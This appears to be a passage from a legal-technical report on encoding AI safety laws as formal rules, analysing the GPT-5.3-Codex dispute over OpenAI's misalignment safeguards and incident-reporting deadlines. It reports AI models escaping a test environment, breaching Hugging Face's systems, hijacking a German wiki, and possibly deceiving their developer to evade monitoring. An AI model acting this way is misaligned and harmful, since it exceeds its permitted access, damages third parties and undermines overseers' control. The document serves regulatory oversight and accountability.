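| released | the provider released the model at time *t* | objective |
| systemic | the model is in the systemic-risk category | objective, if the amount of computation decides |
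| evaluated | evaluation *e* of this model ended at time *t′* | objective |
| labelled_adversarial | the records label test *a* as adversarial | objective |
| documented | a report on test *a* is on file | objective |
| standardised | the evaluation used standardised protocols and tools | subjective |
| state_of_the_art | these protocols and tools reflected the state of the art | subjective |
| adversarial | the testers made a real attempt to provoke harmful behaviour | subjective |
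| targeted | the test aimed to identify and mitigate systemic risks | subjective |

The author counts five of the nine atoms as objective, or 56%. Another reader could split the duty differently and get another figure.

Suppose a provider releases model M on 20 May 2027. Its training used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the provider accepts that M has systemic risk. The log shows that evaluation E1 of the same version ended on 3 May. E1 included test A1, which the records label as adversarial, and a report on A1 is on file. Reduce removes everything the log settles and returns:

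((standardised(E1) and state_of_the_art(E1) and adversarial(A1) and targeted(A1)) or another evaluation of M from before the release turns up and meets the conditions) and the rule holds for all other releases

A human therefore has to decide four questions:

1. Did E1 use standardised protocols and tools?
2. Did they reflect the state of the art?
3. Did the testers in A1 make a real attempt to provoke harmful behaviour?
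4. Did A1 aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks?

If all four answers are yes, the provider has met the duty for M. If any answer is no, only another evaluation could satisfy the duty, and none exists if the log is complete up to 20 May.

The share of objective atoms is higher here than the 34% in HIPAA before the redesign. Yet the program can never establish on its own that a provider of such a model has met the duty. It can only detect a violation, and only when a complete log contains no documented adversarial test before the release.

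The position of "systemic" in the rule also matters, because reduce applies a rule to a specific model only if the log shows that every triggering condition is true. If the rule began "if *m* is released and has systemic risk" and the provider had not recorded how much computation it used, the residual policy would contain no question about M. In the version above, the unknown atom stays in the residual policy, so the auditor has to find out whether M is in the category.

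The words "for some *e*" could cause a different error. A provider may test for cyberattack skills in one evaluation and for help with biological weapons in another, and neither may be enough alone. It would then be better to let *e* stand for the whole set of tests behind a release decision.

### Could a form settle "state of the art"?

The HIPAA redesign works best for facts that the person filling in the form already knows, such as the purpose of a message. Developers could fill in similar fields for three of the four questions about Article 55. They could name the protocol and its version, which a program would check against a list of recognised standards. They could also describe the testers' methods using fixed categories and name the risk each test targeted. Eight of the nine atoms, or 89%, would then be objective. By Garg and colleagues' measure, Article 55 would join the 24 clauses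 that are at least 80% automatic, although the remaining atom is the hardest part of the duty.

A developer can't settle that atom by filling in a field about its own work, because the answer also depends on what others can do. A regulator could publish a dated list of accepted evaluations, and a program could check whether the list included a given protocol on the day of the test. This would make the duty predictable, but the list would take time to update, and a new model might have abilities that none of the listed tests measure. Two teams can also run the same protocol with very different effort, such as a single attempt at each hacking task versus a hundred attempts with better tools. The list would therefore need to set minimum levels of effort, and developers would have little reason to exceed them.

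A signed opinion from an outside expert seems more promising. The expert would state that E1 met the state of the art on 3 May and give reasons, and a program would check the signature, the date and whether the expert was on a list of approved evaluators. That makes "an approved expert endorsed E1" an objective atom, but the expert still has to make the judgement. A developer with five major releases a year might need only five opinions, so cost is a weaker objection than for a hospital with thousands of disclosures a day. The rules should keep "endorsed" separate from "state of the art", because a regulator may have good reason to disagree with an expert the developer chose and paid.

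## Ambiguous rules and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An auditor can know every fact about a case and still be unable to reach a verdict if the rule has more than one defensible reading. The reduce algorithm doesn't cover this situation, because it can leave atoms unknown but takes the formula around them as given. A later log may supply an unknown fact, but a second reading stays defensible until someone with authority rejects it.

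In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called one source of the problem open texture, meaning that general words have borderline cases as well as clear ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover an electric toy car, and no further fact about the toy would settle the question. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove all borderline cases, because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts. A program can treat a term with open texture as a subjective predicate and leave an auditor to decide whether it applies.

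Other ambiguities concern how the parts of a rule fit together. Readers may understand every word and still disagree about whether a phrase states a condition of the duty. A subjective predicate doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the two readings are different formulas. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which may become the first test of SB 53, mainly involves this kind of ambiguity.

### The disputed clause

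In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had put the model in its "High" category for cybersecurity risk. According to Midas, the company had not put in place the safeguards that its own framework required at that level.

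The clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists capability levels with their associated risks and safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One of the four safeguards in the row for High cybersecurity capability is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the developer or sabotaging its research.

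That entry doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column on risk does. A sentence there beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" describes the risk of models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

In a note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company called its wording "ambiguous". It had meant, it wrote, to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. For a model *m*, the two readings are:

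- Reading A: cyber_high(*m*), large_internal_use(*m*) ⇒O safeguards(*m*)
- Reading B: cyber_high(*m*), autonomy(*m*), large_internal_use(*m*) ⇒O safeguards(*m*)

The rules contain four atoms, so there are 16 combinations of true and false. The readings give different verdicts in only one, where a High model in large-scale internal use has neither autonomy nor safeguards. OpenAI's defence is that GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model, for which the framework required no safeguards.

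### Running both readings on the facts

Neither capability was certain. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, and it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary, not sufficient, for High capability, and the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had High capability, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

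OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

Whoever encodes the rule therefore has to decide what each predicate means. "High" could mean that OpenAI treats the model as High or that the model has the capability. "Autonomy" could mean that OpenAI has found it, that the model has it, or that nobody has ruled it out. The table gives the verdict for each combination.

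| Meaning of "High" | Reading A | Reading B: OpenAI found autonomy | Reading B: model has autonomy | Reading B: nobody has ruled autonomy out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats the model as High | violated | satisfied | undetermined | violated |
| The model really is High | undetermined | satisfied | undetermined | undetermined |

These verdicts assume that the required safeguards were missing and that the internal use was "large-scale". OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex but reviewed actions only afterwards, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Large-scale use seems likely at a company that builds its software with Codex, but the framework doesn't define the term, so it is a smaller case of open texture within the dispute.

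A better test of the model could settle the "undetermined" verdicts, but not which column to use. The choice of predicates matters as much as the choice of reading, since even reading B produces a violation if autonomy is assumed until someone rules it out. The top row seems more appropriate, because OpenAI's own note refers to deployments "classified as High" and a program can find a classification in the records much more easily than a capability.

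### The arguments for each reading

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of blaming the text after failing to either follow its plan or update it before the release. Zvi Mowshowitz also calls the passage unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The Midas Project adds that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

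The layout of the framework supports them. The safeguards column contains the requirement and attaches no condition about autonomy. The risk column explains why the safeguards exist, which doesn't necessarily limit when they apply. A second table also calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also required autonomy, it would add little to that. But this argument has limits, because the second table lists only "potential" responses, and the response here is a report, not the safeguards themselves.

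The text also supports OpenAI's reading. The sentence about autonomy is the only part of the row that describes a risk from the model itself rather than from people misusing it. Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a harm could occur. If a model can't act alone for long, the danger described in the autonomy sentence may not arise.

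At least one reader also found the rule unclear before anyone had a stake in this model. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It added that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger and that the framework was unclear on this point. The post is very critical of OpenAI, so its author had no obvious reason to invent an ambiguity that would help the company.

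An appendix to the framework brings the two readings closer by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can help meet the standard for misalignment safeguards. Under reading A, a developer could therefore comply by showing that its model can't act autonomously. Under reading B, the duty doesn't apply until the model counts as autonomous. The dispute is then largely about who bears the risk when nobody knows whether a model can act autonomously. Without a robust test, OpenAI would have found it hard to prove that its model couldn't.

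Reading A fits the text better, mainly because the appendix gives autonomy a role without making it an unstated condition. But the 2025 post gives reading B some support.

Critics also dispute the result that OpenAI gets under reading B. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI must treat autonomy as it treated cyber capability, and assume it is present until tests rule it out. He also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for the previous Codex model. According to OpenAI's own system card, US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks. None of this proves that the model could complete an attack unaided, but it weakens the case for recording autonomy as false instead of unknown.

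The framework doesn't require the precaution that Mowshowitz wants. It treats long-range autonomy as a "research category" with no High or Critical level of its own, so OpenAI had no autonomy threshold to apply to the model. His argument is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's consistency than as an interpretation of the framework.

### How SB 53 makes a company's text binding

A dispute over a voluntary policy would normally have no legal consequences. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, which is part of SB 53, changes this by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. With O_F for a duty in the framework and O_S for a duty under state law, the effect is roughly

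O_F(*x*) → O_S(*x*)

Any ambiguity in the framework therefore makes the duty under state law ambiguous too. Under section 22757.15 of the same code, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements also covers statements about compliance with the framework, but it exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption applies only to statements, so if a court adopted reading A, OpenAI might escape liability for saying it had complied, but its sincere belief in reading B wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards.

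Whether the system card could settle the dispute depends on whether its note explained the framework or changed it. If the note only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had no change to publish, and the explanation applied to GPT-5.3-Codex from the start. If the note materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Counting from the card's date of 5 February, that period ended on 7 March. An amendment would also presumably apply only from its own date, so it would be a weak defence for an internal deployment that had already begun.

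The law lets a system card serve as the transparency report for a new model but gives it no power to amend a framework. The framework has its own amendment procedure, in which a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes before OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI also promised to make its meaning more explicit in "future versions" of the framework, which suggests it didn't regard the card as a new version. The card is better seen as evidence of what OpenAI meant, and fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI wrote the note when one of the two readings would have put its new model in breach.

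### What has happened since

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* and reported no enforcement action. Writing for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

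On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document to cover its legal duties in place of the Preparedness Framework. The new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for having two documents, since they define catastrophic risk differently and the new one must also satisfy the EU's Code of Practice.

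The disputed clause is not in the new framework. Its second cyber tier repeats much of the old definition of High, but no fixed list of safeguards follows from it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. As a rule, this would be

unacceptable_risk(*m*) ⇒O ¬deploy(*m*)

This removes the argument about autonomy, but it replaces a fairly specific duty with one that depends almost entirely on a subjective predicate. A log could have shown whether OpenAI had classified a model as High and filed a safeguards report, but it can't show whether a risk was acceptable.

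Anthropic had earlier separated its compliance framework from its voluntary policy. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared on 19 December, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher argues that the framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and attaches no binding mitigations to its risk levels. Mowshowitz sees a related problem in the Codex case, where the law would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

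In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, renewed his charge, arguing that a model able to do this clearly has long-range autonomy. If he is right, OpenAI was required to have the safeguards for any large-scale internal use under both reading A and reading B. The remaining questions would be whether it had them, and whether SB 53 still bound it to the Preparedness Framework after the change in May.

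The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states, not including California, responded to the hacking but not to the Codex dispute. They asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it can run them in a controlled way. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This would add to the statute some of the protection that the disputed clause was meant to provide against a model misbehaving inside a company.

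### Choosing a reading, running several, or asking

Someone encoding a clause like this can choose one reading and record the choice. The record should give the rejected reading, the reasons and the name of the person who decided. LegalRuleML can mark rules as alternative interpretations of the same text. Choosing one reading keeps the program simple, and reading A is the safe choice for a developer checking itself. Reading B applies only when all the conditions of reading A are true, so a developer that complies with A also complies with B. However, the developer may build safeguards it wasn't required to build.

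A regulator has less reason to adopt the strictest reading, because it may have to defend the result in court. It could check the logs under every defensible reading and report where the verdicts differ. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the report might read "violated under A, satisfied under B if OpenAI's finding on autonomy is accepted". Labeling the result "undetermined" would be misleading, because an auditor might spend weeks looking for a missing record when the ambiguity is in the rule.

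Testing several readings gets harder as ambiguities accumulate. Ten clauses with two readings each give 1,024 versions of the rule base. Most of these clauses will affect different verdicts, so a program can usually test them separately. Deciding which readings are defensible is harder, since a company with good lawyers can produce a favourable reading of almost any clause. Someone independent of the company should approve the list of readings before the program runs.

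The third option is to ask the rule-maker, which for a safety framework is the developer, who also has to obey the rule. The developer's answer is most useful before anyone knows which models it will affect. If OpenAI had added a dated clarification to its framework in 2025, an encoder could have used the new wording for every later release. After a disputed release, it would be better to ask a court, but a court can answer only if the Attorney General brings a case.

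### Does formal encoding expose ambiguity or hide it?

Supporters of formal rules can cite this case. Anyone encoding the cybersecurity row has to decide whether "autonomy" belongs among the conditions. OpenAI published the framework on 15 April 2025, almost ten months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone who had written both rules that spring and compared them on all 16 combinations would have found the one on which they differ, and OpenAI could have fixed the text before the release. Testing the rules only on real releases would not have revealed the difference in time, because no earlier model had counted as High in cybersecurity.

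But that person would first have had to notice that there were two rules to write. An encoder who looked only at the safeguards column would have written only reading A. The comparison of "must not" and "need not" in the Article 20 example shows how easily even specialists make this mistake. The LessWrong post identifies the ambiguity in the framework without formal logic, by comparing the tables with the appendix.

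The choice between readings is also harder to see once it is in the code. If a program that uses reading A reports that OpenAI violated its framework, the verdict looks like a finding from the log, although it depends on a legal view that OpenAI disputes. The opposite choice would be just as hard to see in a program that uses reading B, and a company that checks itself has an incentive to prefer that reading.

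Ambiguities would be more likely to come to light if two people encoded the framework separately. A program could then compare their rules on every combination of facts and list the cases where they differ. The comparison wouldn't catch an assumption that both people share, so a lawyer should still read the clause alongside the rules. A second encoding would roughly double the work of writing the rules, which is practical for a framework of about 20 pages but less so for the whole AI Act.

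## Incident-reporting deadlines and when the clock starts

Incident reporting seems to be the duty on frontier AI developers best suited to log checking, because most of the rules set the deadline in hours or days. But a program also needs the start time, which is usually when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a log may not record that moment. The best-documented test case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while OpenAI was testing them.

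### What each rule requires

| Rule | What starts the clock | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | not stated | a serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "without undue delay" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | a serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
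| EU Code of Practice | the provider becomes aware that its model was involved | a serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | the developer discovers the incident | a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
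| New York, RAISE Act | the developer learns of the incident | a critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must directly or indirectly cause one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
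- serious harm to property or the environment.

The states define a critical safety incident more narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

Article 73 has the most detailed timing rules, and they are harder to encode than a fixed deadline because the 15 days are only an outer limit. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. If a provider establishes this on day 3 and reports on day 14, it has probably broken the law, even though it would pass a 15-day check.

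The clock can also start when the deployer learns of an incident. Suppose a hospital notices on 1 March that a diagnostic system has seriously harmed a patient, and tells the provider on 10 March. Read literally, Article 73 gives the provider until 16 March, but a program that has only the provider's log would calculate 25 March.

If the patient dies on 13 March, the limit becomes ten days. Ten days from 1 March is 11 March, two days before the death. The rule makes sense only if the death counts as a new incident, with a deadline ten days after the provider or the hospital learns of it. Whoever encodes Article 73 has to decide whether to treat the death as a new incident, because this isn't specified in the text.

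None of this detail applies to general-purpose models. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) expressly excludes incidents under Article 55. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for those incidents. act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. For timing, a provider has to rely on "without undue delay" or on the Code.

### California's duty as a rule

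The California duty is an achievement obligation with a deadline. For an incident *i*, in the temporal logic that MonPoly uses, it becomes

always ((discovered(*i*) and critical(*i*)) → eventually_[0,15 d] reported(*i*))

"Reported" has to mean reported to California's Office of Emergency Services. A blog post or a call to the victim doesn't count, although the log may record either as "incident disclosed".

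The predicate "critical" needs a human decision. A log alone can't settle "discovered" either, because a developer can discover an incident in stages. It may first see unusual activity, then learn that someone has broken into another company, and only later find that its own model was responsible. Each stage has its own time stamp, and the formula doesn't specify which one counts.

### The day OpenAI learned of its own role

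OpenAI's technical report on the incident supplies most of the dates below. The deadlines count the day after each event as day one.

| Possible start | What happened | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | a monitoring alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | a second alert; OpenAI takes an internal system offline | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
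| 11 July | the main breach begins, and lasts until 13 July | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| 19 July | a third alert, which OpenAI doesn't yet connect with Hugging Face | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its own role and tells Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its role publicly | 24 July | 26 July | 5 August |

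The 72-hour column is illustrative, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. SB 53 was already in force at the time of the incident. Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, after the incident. Article 73 is also illustrative, because the Commission expected it to apply from August 2026 but legislators have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

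The best date for when OpenAI became aware of its role in the breach is 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and saw that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI didn't know about its role until a week after the breach.

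Even then, OpenAI had evidence that its models "may have been involved", not proof. Still, 20 July is the more sensible start for the Code's clock. The clock could arguably start a little later, when the company was sure, but then a developer could postpone every deadline by investigating slowly.

Checking a 72-hour deadline requires times as well as dates. If OpenAI found the evidence at 09:00 on 20 July, the period ended at 09:00 on 23 July. A report sent that afternoon would have been late, but a program with only the dates would have to return "undetermined".

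### Whether June and July were one incident

The June alert matters because OpenAI could have acted on it two weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists it among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a criticism of OpenAI's security, but it doesn't show that a reporting deadline began on 27 June.

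The Hugging Face breach began on 11 July, so the 27 June alert can start the clock for it only if the June and July events were a single incident already under way in June. If they were two incidents, the alert could start a clock only for the June one. According to OpenAI, the June incident involved its own research environment, so by itself it probably wasn't reportable under any of the five rules.

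There are reasons to treat the June and July activity as one incident. Responders traced the June alert to ExploitGym, the same cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running in July, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, describes the July activity as a resumption of something OpenAI had tried to stop. But OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and dates the events that led to the breach from 8 July. It would be reasonable to divide the record at this break of a few days, which included a repair, or at the end of the evaluation programme.

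Treating them as one incident still doesn't justify starting the clock in June. A 15-day period starting on 27 June would have ended on 12 July, while the breach was going on. A report filed by then could have described the June activity but not the break-in that made the case serious. For an incident that gets worse over time, the clock should start when the developer knows the facts that make it reportable, because otherwise the deadline can pass before there is anything to report.

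A program can't determine whether the June and July events are one incident or two, because it relies on the incident numbers in the log. If someone has given both events the same number, the program treats them as one incident, and otherwise as two. A developer could benefit from splitting a case, since the clock starts later if the early part was harmless, or from merging two reportable cases, since one report then covers both. Whoever assigns the numbers should therefore record the reason, and an auditor should be able to run the rule with the events merged and with them split.

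### Whose awareness counts

A company becomes aware of an incident through its employees, who learn things at different times. OpenAI's report says an internal team noticed models with disallowed internet access around 26 May. On-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the models' actions.

None of the five rules in the table specifies which employee's knowledge counts as the developer's. If any employee's knowledge counts, the developer becomes aware of many things that nobody has recognised as important, but if only the leaders' knowledge counts, it can delay its deadlines by passing bad news upwards slowly. A log of tickets and messages can show when each person received an alert, but a lawyer has to say which of those times counts as the moment the company became aware.

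The log records when evidence of an incident arrived, so a deadline that runs from that time would be easier to check than one that runs from awareness of the incident. The same is true of the duty to correct in Article 20 of the AI Act. Starting from the evidence would also be stricter, because failing to understand an alert would not excuse a late report.

### Does the incident meet the definitions?

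Deadlines matter only if the event was reportable, and for the Hugging Face breach that is doubtful under most of the rules.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test it against the state laws, which all use the same definition. The three categories that require actual harm don't apply. The fourth has three parts, and all of them must be true:

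- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena think this is possible, but they point out that deception is hard to define and that the public facts in July didn't settle it.
- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** This is arguably true. The test was meant to measure hacking skills on set tasks, and nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
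- **The way it did so showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to establish, because the breach caused no physical injury and little financial loss, while the laws define catastrophic risk by mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

They conclude that coverage is "far from clear". More broadly, they object that a developer often can't know whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, although a report is meant to prompt an investigation. This is also a problem for a formal rule, because if "critical" stays unknown for a month, a program that waits for it to become true won't start the clock until the month is over.

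California's Office of Emergency Services has taken a firmer view. One of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is strong evidence of how the state interprets its own law, but it isn't final, because the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and has announced an investigation into the hack.

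After the hearing, on 26 August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis that bears on the question of deception. Suppose OpenAI first learned from that analysis that the deception category applied. If the clock starts when the developer discovers that an incident is critical, the 15 days would have run until 10 September. If it starts when the developer discovers the underlying event, the report would have been overdue from 5 August, three weeks before OpenAI knew it was required.

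The EU definition is wider in some respects, because it covers harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights and doesn't require mass casualties. The intrusion may have seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or exposed personal data in breach of EU law, but neither is obvious from the public accounts. The Code fits the event much better because it has a deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code in full, so the most natural EU deadline is 25 July, five days after it found evidence of its role. But a voluntary code may not be able to make an event reportable if the Act's own definition doesn't cover it.

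### The research exemption

The AI Act might not apply to the incident at all. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters argues that this exclusion probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules, because the evaluation was internal and the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market.

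The argument is strongest for the model that did most of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this was an internal research model that OpenAI never placed on the market. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and Forlini describes it as "now-released" in an article of 26 August. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in early July, the exemption for testing before release wouldn't cover it. A program could check this from the model's EU release date if the log links the incident to both models. If the log links it only to the main model, the program could wrongly treat the whole incident as exempt.

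Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions". The exception seems to cover only deliberate trials, because the Act's rules on such testing involve a written plan and the informed consent of participants. The argument that it also covers a test that reached another company's servers, whatever OpenAI intended, therefore seems weak.

Article 55 provides a better argument against the exemption. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. On this reading, OpenAI could have breached its duty to assess risks even if it had no duty to report. The Act's text supports both sides, so a court may have to decide.

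In a rule base, the exemption works as a defeater:

- *r*₁: aware(*p*, *i*), serious(*i*) ⇒O report(*p*, *i*)
- *r*₂: only_premarket_testing(*i*) blocks *r*₁
- *r*₃: real_world_test(*i*) blocks *r*₂

Here *p* is the provider. If the log doesn't show when a model went on the market, *r*₂ can't take effect and the duty stands. A provider that relies on the exemption would therefore have to produce the dates. A regulator may like that result, but whoever writes the rules should choose it deliberately, because the Act doesn't expressly say who must prove that the exemption applies.

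### Reports filed and the Commission's inquiries

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, had each informed them "bilaterally" before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If that is right, OpenAI contacted the Commission by 21 July, at most a day or so after it found evidence of its role and well within the Code's five days. This doesn't settle whether a private briefing counts as a report under Article 55, which requires "relevant information" and possible corrective measures but doesn't prescribe a form.

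The Commission has confirmed only one formal report, and it concerns a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson refused to give the filing date. Without that date, a program can't check whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay" or met any other deadline. The incident also caused no demonstrated harm, so none of the Code's numbered deadlines clearly applies to it.

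The dates of the Hugging Face incident are public, but neither OpenAI nor the authorities have publicly confirmed a formal incident report. That does not imply a violation. The California Legislature's text of the law exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, and developers file them through a confidential channel. The AI Act also protects the information that providers submit. Outsiders would see no report whether OpenAI had filed on time, filed late or had no duty to file. Only the developer and the authority that should have received a report can check whether one is missing.

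In October, the Commission's AI Office went beyond informal talks and sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concern security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

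*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the break-ins affected organisations based in the EU. None of the published questions concerns a missed deadline, and the requests are not a finding that either company broke the law.

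### Making awareness visible in the log

A developer could make its reporting duties easier to check by keeping an incident register. Each entry would have an identifier and the times when someone read the first alert, linked the event to a model, decided how severe the event was, and sent a report to each authority. A program can use those times to compute every deadline, warn staff before one expires, and list any missing reports.

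The program could also require someone to make the decision on time. For an alert *a* that responders investigate, an internal rule could be

always (investigated(*a*) → eventually_[0,24 h] classified(*a*))

where "classified" means that a named person has recorded whether the event might be reportable. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. This rule would have required a second decision, on reporting, by 28 June if the investigation took place on the day of the alert. It wouldn't have ensured that the decision was right. Applying it to every alert would also be impractical, since Küsters warns that a warning sign that appears across millions of runs is of little use for detection.

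People would still have to decide when the company became aware, whether the harm was serious enough and where one incident ended and the next began. A program can identify which of these decisions affect the result. Suppose OpenAI had filed a report in California on 21 July and the incident was reportable. The report would have met the 15-day deadline from every start in the table except 27 June and 5 July, so the only timing question left would be whether the earlier events belonged to the same incident. Under a 72-hour rule, the same report would have been late if the clock started on 16 July and on time if it started on 19 July. Lawyers would then also have to decide whether OpenAI should have suspected its own models when it read Hugging Face's announcement.

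## How far to trust a result of no violations

A regulator, auditor or board member usually sees only the final report of a check, not the decisions behind it. The report may list no violations because the company met all its duties. It may also list none because a duty never arose, the log lacks the event that would have triggered it, someone counted undetermined cases as passes, or the rules cover only the easy duties.

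### Passing without a test

A rule such as "if an incident occurs, report it within 72 hours" is true of every log that contains no incident. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. In a year without incidents, a developer with no reporting procedure therefore gets the same result as one with a well-rehearsed procedure.

The program can reveal such passes by counting how often each rule applied. A count of zero is normal for a rule about critical incidents but suspicious for one about everyday events. In a log with thousands of uses of data, a count near zero would have exposed the timing error in the translated DAPRECO rule on consent. The count for a rule about deployment also falls to zero if a software update renames "model deployed" to "model released" and nobody changes the rule. If a duty rarely arises, an auditor can add an invented violation to a copy of the log and check whether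 the program finds it.

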